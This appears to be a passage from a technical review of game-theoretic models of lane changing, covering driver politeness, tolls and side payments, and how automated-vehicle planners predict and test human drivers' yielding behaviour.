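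Taguiam, Pacson and Palmiano (2019), in *Exploratory Study in Calibrating the Politeness Factor of MOBIL*, estimated *p* for drivers in the Philippines. They found that a negative value, which earlier studies had read as malice, does not always mean ill intent. Of their four driver types, the advantageous, altruistic and egoistic drivers were making discretionary lane changes and the "thwart" drivers mandatory ones. MOBIL's formula suggests why a necessary lane change can look malicious. If a driver who has to reach an exit loses 0.5 m/s² of acceleration by changing lanes and reduces the lag driver's acceleration by 1 m/s², the change satisfies the formula only when *p* is below −0.7.

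In *Eliminating Uncertainty of Driver's Social Preferences for Lane Change Decision-Making*, Deng, Khajepour and colleagues used highD recordings of cars cutting in on German roads. They criticise earlier models for assigning weights to driving styles without evidence from real driving, and instead measure aggressiveness by how drivers respond to risk. This is an improvement, but a measure based on risk cannot easily distinguish a considerate driver from a nervous one. The Philippine and German studies also measure different things, so they do not show which country's drivers are more courteous.

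### Cooperation among strangers

People often cooperate because they expect to meet again, a mechanism called direct reciprocity. *Traffic Games* (Cortés-Berrueco, Gershenson and Stephens, 2016) leaves it out of its traffic simulation because the same two drivers rarely meet twice in a lane change. Repeat meetings are more likely in a jam, but few drivers change lanes there. The simulation does include a form of reputation, in which drivers may recognise someone who has behaved badly towards others, and a form of kinship, which represents acquaintances or fellow citizens.

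The simulated drivers travel round a two-lane loop 600 metres long. A cooperative driver signals, makes room for others who signal, and changes lanes only if the car behind can keep its speed. A defecting driver does not signal and changes lanes whenever the car behind could avoid a crash, even by emergency braking. After each encounter, drivers become one percentage point more or less likely to cooperate, depending on whether cooperating or defecting has worked better for them.

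Cooperation spread only at intermediate traffic densities, regardless of whether all or none of the drivers were cooperative at the start. When every driver's reputation was known, cooperation was high and lane changes caused less emergency braking, but traffic moved worst, with both lanes jammed at 50 vehicles per kilometre. Drivers who learned only from their own gains and losses in speed kept traffic moving better but caused more emergency braking.

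Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues had no data on how often real drivers cooperate, so they tried a wide range of rates. Their simulation shows that courtesy could survive among drivers who seek speed, but it does not show that courtesy arose this way.

### The social gap

Courtesy is worth encouraging if selfish lane changes make drivers worse off as a group. Ji and Levinson estimated how much worse off by comparing two versions of a game for discretionary lane changes. In the self-interested version, each driver minimises their own cost, and in the social version, the pair minimises their combined cost. The cost combines lost time, valued at $25 an hour, with the expected cost of a crash, which depends on closing speed, distance and the energy of the impact.

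The model was calibrated on 744 cases from US Highway 101. Its self-interested version predicted that nearly all lane changers would press ahead and almost no drivers in the target lane would yield. In the recorded data, about 74% of lane changers pressed ahead and about 12% of drivers in the target lane yielded. Real drivers were therefore more accommodating than this version predicted, although caution or errors in the model could also explain the difference.

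For the comparison itself, Ji and Levinson simulated a lane changer travelling at 20 metres per second who starts 15 to 30 metres *behind* a car in the target lane, which is travelling at 15. The result depends on that distance:

- Below 19.2 metres, the self-interested drivers choose at random, as in a mixed equilibrium, and sometimes end up in the most expensive outcome.
- Between 19.2 and 22.8 metres, a driver gains by being selfish but the pair loses. Ji and Levinson call this loss the social gap.
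- Above 22.8 metres, both versions give the same result, because pressing ahead carries little risk.

The largest social gap was $0.0031, which is less than half a second of one driver's time at $25 an hour. It fell to $0.0018 when the lane changer was travelling at 22 metres per second. However, the calibration divided the cost of a crash by about 3,000 to match the recordings, so these amounts are not ordinary dollars, and a different factor would give a different gap. Ji and Levinson call the results stylised.

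### Tolls on lane changes

Ji, Ramezani and Levinson (2023), in *Pricing lane changes*, proposed charging the lane changer a toll and paying a reward to a lag driver who yields. They first fitted a game to 1,125 discretionary lane changes from US 101 and Interstate 80.

In the fitted payoffs, the constants for changing lanes and for not yielding are both negative, and Ji and colleagues conclude that drivers are more altruistic than the model assumes. The evidence for this is weak. The constant for changing lanes applies even when the change does not disadvantage the lag driver, so it could reflect the effort of changing lanes. The constant for not yielding could reflect fear, because the lag driver's safety penalty in the model is the same whether they yield to a merge or not.

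The model's accuracy is also less impressive than it seems. On the US 101 test data, it predicted the lane changer's choice correctly in 4,428 of 5,050 observations, exactly as many as always predicting "stay" would get right, although it did detect 79% of the lane changes. The reported 87% accuracy for both drivers' choices together cannot be right, because by the paper's own counts the model predicted the lag driver's choice correctly in only 84% of cases.

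Ji and colleagues then simulated two kinds of toll on a 640-metre stretch of motorway. The amount of the first depends on the individual encounter. The second discourages moves into crowded lanes and charges all drivers the same amount at a given moment. The table gives the results for half an hour of heavy traffic, at 2,000 vehicles per hour in each lane.

| | Toll by encounter | Toll by crowding |
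|---|---|---|
| **Lane changes** | −26.5% | −6.2% |
| **Total travel time** | −20.1% | −24.3% |
| **Near-collisions** | −81.5% | −83.4% |
| **Tolls collected** | $1,091 | $702 |
| **Rewards paid** | $558 | $516 |

In medium traffic, near-collisions fell by 62% and 40%, but travel time hardly changed. The simulated drivers recalculate an equilibrium with the toll included, so they respond to it perfectly. Real drivers would have to notice and understand a price that changes from moment to moment. The study lists one related scheme that was tested with people in a driving simulator, Zimmermann and colleagues' (2018) system of virtual rewards and penalties.

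In the paper's dense-traffic example, both drivers get 2 if neither gives way. Ji and colleagues describe this as the result of selfish play, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because the lane changer would get 6 by staying and the lag driver would get 5 by yielding. The example has the same two equilibria as the merging game, and the drivers' difficulty is agreeing on one of them, which suggests that selfishness is not always the problem.

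A reward for yielding can make merge/yield the only equilibrium in the merging game, which no politeness weight could do. If the lag driver receives 2.5 for yielding, whatever the lane changer does, then yielding to a driver who waits is worth 2.5, compared with 2 for holding. The game is still non-cooperative, because only the payoffs have changed.

### Enforceable side payments

In *Pay to change lanes*, connected cars instead agree on a price for the lane change. The agreement has to be binding, because otherwise a lag driver could take the money and close the gap. This makes it a cooperative game, in which the cars choose the outcome with the highest total payoff and then divide that payoff.

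In the paper's example, the lane changer would save 2.26 seconds and values time at $10 an hour, so the gap is worth $0.0062 to them. The lag driver values time at $25 an hour but would save only 0.34 seconds by refusing, which is worth $0.0023. The lane changer pays $0.0031, and each driver is $0.0031 better off. The driver with the lower value of time buys the gap because they save much more time. Payments can also go the other way, from a lag driver to a lane changer who agrees to stay put. Drivers who cannot or will not pay can bargain without money, and each has an even chance of going first.

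In simulations, drivers who valued time highly mostly paid and travelled faster, while the others lost a little time and earned money. Both groups benefited on average, most of all in heavy traffic that still left room to change lanes. Lying about the value of time reduced a driver's benefit, which the paper presents as a sign, but not proof, that the scheme rewards honesty.

The price depends on what would happen without a deal, which the paper's method takes to be a crash because neither driver gives way. The paper assumes that a crash is equally bad for both drivers, so it does not affect the price. In the merging game, however, the lane changer would lose 5 in a crash and the lag driver 4, and the same method sets the price at 1.5. If both lost 4, the price would be 1. A lorry driver, who has less to fear from a collision with a small car, could therefore charge more for the same gap.

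## Using the model in an automated vehicle

An automated vehicle's planner is the software that chooses its path and speed. A traditional planner first predicts where the surrounding cars will go, then looks for a path between them. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) object that this treats other cars as obstacles whose paths the vehicle cannot influence. In dense traffic, a vehicle with this kind of planner may never find a gap, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem. A game-theoretic planner predicts how the lag driver would respond to each manoeuvre the vehicle could make. It chooses the manoeuvre with the best expected result, begins it and replans as the lag driver responds.

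### What a wrong estimate costs

With the first section's payoffs, the lane changer's expected payoff from merging is 8*q* − 5, where *q* is the probability that the lag driver yields, so an automated vehicle should merge only when *q* is above 5/8. If the planner estimates *q* at 0.8 when the true value is 0.5, the predicted payoff is 1.4 per merge but the actual average is −1, and half of the merges end in conflict instead of the predicted fifth.

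The designer can add a margin by requiring a higher estimated chance of yielding before the vehicle merges. The table shows the effect if the true chance is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across encounters. The first three results are for a planner whose estimates are exact, and the last is for one whose estimates are 0.3 too high, capped at 1.

| Merge if the estimate is above | Encounters with a merge | Encounters with a conflict | Average payoff | Average payoff, estimates 0.3 too high |
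|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.625** | 37.5% | 7.0% | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| **0.8** | 20% | 2.0% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| **0.9** | 10% | 0.5% | 0.26 | 0.56 |

With exact estimates, adding a margin that raises the threshold from 0.625 to 0.8 prevents most conflicts but lowers the average payoff by 22%. In about one encounter in eight, the vehicle also misses a gap that the lag driver would have opened. With estimates that are too high, the same margin more than doubles the average payoff. The best margin therefore depends on how wrong the estimates are. A designer can check the estimates by taking all the merges for which the planner estimated a 0.8 probability of yielding and seeing whether about 80% of the lag drivers yielded. Encounters in which the vehicle waited are less informative, because nobody finds out whether the lag driver would have yielded.

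A real crash is far worse than the table's payoff of −5. If the payoff for a conflict is −297 instead, the vehicle should merge only when the probability that the other driver will yield is above 99%. A planner can rarely predict an unfamiliar driver's behaviour with that much certainty, so it needs either more information about the driver or a safe way to abandon the merge.

### A long game that guides a short plan

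A game that covers a whole merge in realistic detail takes too long to solve while driving, so Fisac and colleagues divide the work. A strategic planner solves a five-second game with a simplified model of the cars, and a tactical planner works out the next half second with a detailed one. In the simpler of two versions, the strategic planner works as follows:

1. It describes each situation by three numbers: how far the automated car is ahead of the other car, its position across the road, and the difference in speed. A grid of these numbers contains about 74,000 situations.
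2. It starts at the end of the five seconds and works backwards in half-second steps. For each situation and each action by the automated car, it calculates how good each reply would be for the human driver, including what would happen afterwards.
3. It converts these values into probabilities with the logit formula.
4. It averages the automated car's own payoff over the possible replies and selects the action with the highest average.
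5. It stores the resulting value of every situation in a table.

On the road, the tactical planner would then look for the path that maximises

reward over the next half second + stored value of the situation at the end

The stored value lets the half-second plan account for the longer game. For instance, the car may start to accelerate now to reach a position from which it can probably merge later. Fisac and colleagues calculated the table of stored values in advance, and a vehicle would need different tables for other kinds of road.

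At each step the automated car is the leader, as in a Stackelberg solution, but the human driver responds only to the car's current action. An earlier planner by Sadigh and colleagues (2016) assumes that the human driver adapts to the automated car's whole future path, which the driver cannot see.

In one simulated merge, the automated car started behind a human-driven car in the next lane. It overtook but never moved over when it used only the tactical planner, but merged in front once the strategic planner was added. In another test, both cars started in the same lane, and the automated car used the second version of the strategic planner, which also allowed for lane changes by the human driver. The automated car first drove up close behind the other car because the game predicted that its driver would move aside. If the driver did not, the automated car changed lanes to overtake.

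Fisac and colleagues rewarded the automated car for being ahead, which can encourage tailgating that few people would want. They point out that a designer can also penalise the car for making others manoeuvre abruptly.

The planner's decision also depends on its confidence in its driver model. Fisac and colleagues vary this confidence with a number that works like the rationality parameter λ. In the overtaking test, the car overtook when this number was 1 and stayed behind when it was below 0.3. The merging table shows why, because yielding is worth 5 more than holding once a lag driver sees the vehicle merging. The predicted chance of yielding is therefore 99% if λ is 1 and 82% if it is 0.3. When λ is below about 0.1, the chance falls below 5/8 and the vehicle waits.

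### Estimating the lag driver's aggressiveness

Drivers differ, and Yu, Tseng and Langari's controller allows for this by estimating how aggressive the other driver is. Liu, Masoud and Zhu, in *Impact of Sharing Driving Attitude Information*, study a game of this type in which aggressiveness, *q*ₐ, runs from −3 to 3. Apart from a factor for comfort, each driver's payoff is

(1 − β) × safety + β × space, where β = 1 / (1 + e^(−*q*ₐ))

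Safety depends on the shortest time gap to another vehicle, while space depends on keeping others from moving in ahead. The most cautious driver gives space 5% of the weight and wants a three-second gap, while the most aggressive gives space 95% and accepts a one-second gap. *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024) uses a similar weighting for a car that cuts in, but the game controls only the car's speed and a separate controller steers.

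The planner can't observe aggressiveness, but it can calculate how drivers with different values would respond and compare this with what the lag driver does. Suppose the planner starts with a 50% chance that the lag driver will yield, then switches on the indicator. It assumes that 70% of drivers who intend to yield ease off within a second, and that 20% of the others do so too, perhaps because of traffic ahead. If the lag car eases off, the chance of yielding rises to

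0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.78

and the vehicle merges. If the lag car does not ease off, the chance falls to 0.27 and the vehicle waits. One second of observation has turned a merge with an expected loss of 1 into a choice between waiting and a merge worth about 1.2.

The result depends on the assumption that 20% of drivers who do not intend to yield ease off anyway. In stop-and-go traffic, perhaps half of them do, because the car in front is braking. The true chance of yielding is then only 0.58, and the vehicle merges when it should wait. A planner therefore has to take the car in front into account before it treats braking as a sign of yielding.

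*A Game Theoretic Model Predictive Controller With Aggressiveness Estimation* (2019) combines these steps for a mandatory lane change. The vehicle signals, solves a Stackelberg game with each nearby candidate car and selects one to interact with. It then estimates that driver's aggressiveness from the response and completes the lane change.

### How a wrong driver model shows

A planner that overestimates other drivers' aggressiveness misses chances to change lanes. Liu and colleagues simulated 49 combinations of aggressiveness, testing each in a move to a slower lane and a move to a faster one. When the lane changer assumed that the lag vehicle was as aggressive as possible, it completed few lane changes. In the move to a slower lane, this assumption gave the lowest fuel use, the smoothest ride and the longest gaps, mainly because the vehicle so often stayed in its original lane. In the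 move to a faster lane, failed attempts made the ride rougher and used more fuel. Safety and comfort scores can therefore make a planner that rarely changes lanes look good unless researchers also report how many lane changes it completed.

When the lane changer assumed the lag vehicle was as cautious as possible, it completed the most lane changes but left the shortest gaps. In one run it began to move over after about three seconds, cancelled because it could not find a safe path, and tried again two seconds later. A human driver in the lag vehicle might well misread this.

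Forced merges are the more dangerous error. Fisac and colleagues repeated their merging test with a tactical planner that, like Sadigh and colleagues' planner, assumed the human driver would adapt to its path. The automated car began to move over before it had finished overtaking, and hit the other car. The same kind of assumption can also cause needless braking. In the overtaking test, the human driver held a steady 24 metres per second. The automated car, using a planner that looked two seconds ahead, braked abruptly and stayed behind because the planner kept predicting that the driver would accelerate.

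#### A vehicle that drivers can exploit

Other drivers may also learn how the planner behaves. In the merging table, the lag driver does better to hold if the chance of a merge is below 2/7, or about 29%. Suppose lag drivers recognise an automated vehicle and know only how often such vehicles merge. In the table of margins, the vehicle with exact estimates merges in 37.5% of encounters at a threshold of 0.625, so lag drivers do better to yield. At a threshold of 0.8 it merges in only 20%, so they do better to hold. A margin intended to avoid conflicts can therefore make drivers less willing to yield. If the planner learns from these encounters, it lowers its estimates of how likely drivers are to yield and merges even less often.

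An automated vehicle could limit this effect by merging consistently when the lag driver has plenty of room to brake, and being cautious only when the gap is short.

There is little evidence yet on whether people exploit automated vehicles. Chung and colleagues, whose data show Waymo cars cooperating more often than human drivers, cite a field test in which 18 participants accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways around automated vehicles than around human-driven ones, though their car-following did not differ significantly. The participants may have been exploiting the automated vehicles, or they may simply have trusted them to react quickly.

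### Planning for more than one reply

A planner can prepare for several possible responses from the lag driver instead of relying on one prediction. *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2025) describes a planner that prepares for both a lag driver who yields and one who asserts priority. The plan starts with a shared part that should be safe in either case, then divides into branches. In one branch the vehicle merges, and in another it returns to its lane. The vehicle replans ten times a second, so it can change branches as the lag driver's behaviour becomes clearer.

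*An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging with Multi-Modal Behavior Understanding* describes an earlier version of this planner, in which the vehicle can also move to a line between the two lane centres to see how the lag driver responds.

If the vehicle can turn back, so that an abandoned merge has a payoff of −1 instead of −5, the expected payoff of trying to merge is 3*q* − (1 − *q*), or 4*q* − 1. Trying is then worthwhile whenever *q*, the chance that the lag driver yields, is above one in four. But the lag driver may also be less likely to yield, because the vehicle is less committed to merging. The branching plan also assumes that the vehicle will know the lag driver's intention for certain once the common part of the plan is over. If the driver hesitates for longer, the vehicle has less time to turn back.

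#### Mistaken views of the game

The lag driver may be playing a different game from the one in the planner. For example, a driver who believes that automated cars never force their way in will hold, even though yielding would be better if the car did merge. A planner that assumes both sides see the same game could wrongly predict that the driver will yield to a merge, and so cause a conflict.

A hypergame represents such misunderstandings by giving each player their own version of the game. A more detailed hypergame also includes what each player thinks the other's version is. *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to one human driver among several connected automated vehicles. The driver does not know the automated vehicles' true objectives. With the help of a roadside computer, the automated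 vehicles estimate the weights in the driver's objective from the observed path, then use those weights to predict what the driver will do next.

Chen and colleagues prove that if these estimates are correct, the vehicles' best responses form an equilibrium in which no vehicle can do better by changing its response alone, under its own model of the game. This condition is hard to meet because recorded choices often fit several sets of weights. The planner also needs to know where the human driver wants to end up, and finding that out is a large part of a real planner's task. Chen and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, where they report that it learned the weights accurately. Checking this accuracy requires simulated drivers because nobody knows a real person's true weights.

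#### Trust as a running score

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-MARL*, let automated vehicles learn to merge by trial and error in simulation. Each vehicle keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for every neighbour and updates it after each interaction:

new trust = (1 − α) × old trust + α × (1 if the neighbour cooperated, otherwise 0)

A neighbour's action counts as cooperative if it helps the automated vehicle reach its goal, whatever the neighbour's reason for acting. With α at 0.2, a trust score of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after one cooperative act and 0.68 after two, while one uncooperative act lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4. Above a threshold, the vehicle gives more weight to its neighbours' rewards and less to its own as the score rises. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.68 gives the neighbours' rewards 36% of the weight.

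A related planner, *TGLD* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), estimates how much a human driver trusts the automated vehicle. It predicts the driver's motion many times and sorts the predictions into moving forward, dropping back and uncertain. The trust score is the share of predictions that are not uncertain, so a driver who accelerates decisively to shut the vehicle out would score as highly trusting. The score is a poor measure of trust, though it may be useful for measuring how predictable a driver is.

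### Simulated drivers that follow the planner's model

Suppose a designer assumes that 80% of lag drivers yield, and tests the planner on simulated drivers who yield 80% of the time. The vehicle will gain about 1.4 per merge, as the designer expected. Simulating a million merges would make this figure more precise but would not show how the vehicle would perform on a road where 50% of drivers yield. The test can find programming errors and measure how quickly the planner runs, but it is circular as a test of safety because the simulated drivers are programmed to yield as often as the designer assumed.

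Zhang, Han and Grammatico's results show how much the simulated drivers matter. They tested six planners on 100 recorded merging situations, each lasting four seconds. In one version, the other cars repeated their recorded movements whatever the automated car did. In the other, they followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula that makes them brake for a car in front. The 2023 preprint of the same title gives these collision rates:

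| Planner | Other cars repeat recorded movements | Other cars react |
|---|---|---|
| **Several replies, branching plan** | 0% | 0% |
| **Nash equilibrium, single plan** | 0% | 0% |
| **Stackelberg solution** | 1% | 0% |
| **Assumes that others always yield** | 1% | 0% |
| **Potential game** | 6% | 2% |
| **Joint Nash paths for all vehicles** | 5% | 1% |

The planner that assumes others always yield has a perfect record when the simulated drivers do make room. The branching planner has a similar advantage in that test, because it predicts other cars with a modified version of the car-following formula that the simulated drivers use. Replaying recordings avoids this circularity, but a recorded car will drive into a merging vehicle that any real driver would brake for. The samples are also too small to rank the first four planners in the table, since a planner with no collisions in 100 situations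 could still have a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

In one situation, the recorded lag car slowed for a second and then sped up. The planner that assumed the car would yield collided with it, while the branching planner abandoned the merge and returned to its lane.

The same difficulty affects the other studies. The "human" drivers in *Trust-MARL* follow the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL, so they cannot gain or lose trust. The simulated driver in Fisac and colleagues' tests plans a short path and correctly predicts what the automated car will do in the next half second, which few people could do. Liu and colleagues give the lane changer a wrong value for the other vehicle's aggressiveness, but both vehicles still play the same type of game, so the study doesn't test what happens when the lag driver isn't playing that game at all.

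A better test would use several driver models that the planner's designers did not build. The communication-based model from the coupled simulator would be a good choice, because its drivers respond to perceived risk rather than solving a game. The designers could then find out, before the planner is used in real traffic, whether it merges safely only among drivers who reason as it assumes.

The measured benefit of the game also depends on the baseline planner. *Planning Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering in Work Zones Through Game-Theoretic Trajectory Generation* (2026) added a game to two kinds of simulated vehicle, one partly automated (level 2) and one that drives itself under set conditions (level 4). Conflicts fell from 526 to 343 per minute with the level 2 vehicles, whose original planner was poor, but only from 288 to 286 with the level 4 vehicles, whose planner was better.

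### Tests with people

*TGLD* reports the most informative of these experiments with human participants. Pan and colleagues recruited 36 drivers, half of them aggressive and half defensive according to a questionnaire, for a driving simulator with a 360-degree screen. An automated car on an on-ramp turned on its indicator, and the participant decided whether to yield. Afterwards they completed a trust questionnaire, which put 21 cases in a high-trust group and 15 in a low-trust group.

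Among defensive drivers with high trust, the median of the shortest headway to the automated car was 2.44 seconds. Among those with low trust, it fell as low as 0.84 seconds. Pan and colleagues conclude that low trust leads to less stable reactions. But the participants reported their trust after the merge, so an uncomfortable encounter could equally have lowered it.

Pan and colleagues also compared the planner with a version without the trust score. With the score, average speeds were 13 to 15 metres per second instead of 11 to 13, and the ride was smoother. The shortest headway did not differ significantly, and neither version had a collision. They describe the comparison as a set of identical simulations and do not say whether people drove in them, so the benefit of the trust score may not have been tested with human drivers.

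Researchers have tested two other planners with human drivers in simulators. *A Game Theoretic Model Predictive Controller With Aggressiveness Estimation* reports safe lane changes among human and simulated drivers. *Brain-Inspired Modelling and Decision-making for Human-Like Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (2022) combines a game with an estimate of aggressiveness based on recorded driving, and reports human-like decisions. Testing with people is an advance on using only simulated drivers, because people can respond in ways the designers did not foresee.

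None of these planners was tested in road traffic, and Zhang, Han and Grammatico list validation on hardware as future work. The 36 cases in *TGLD* are one per participant, too few for anyone to learn how the vehicle behaves and exploit it. To find out whether drivers learn to close gaps, researchers would have to let the same people meet the same planner many times and record whether they yield less often over time.
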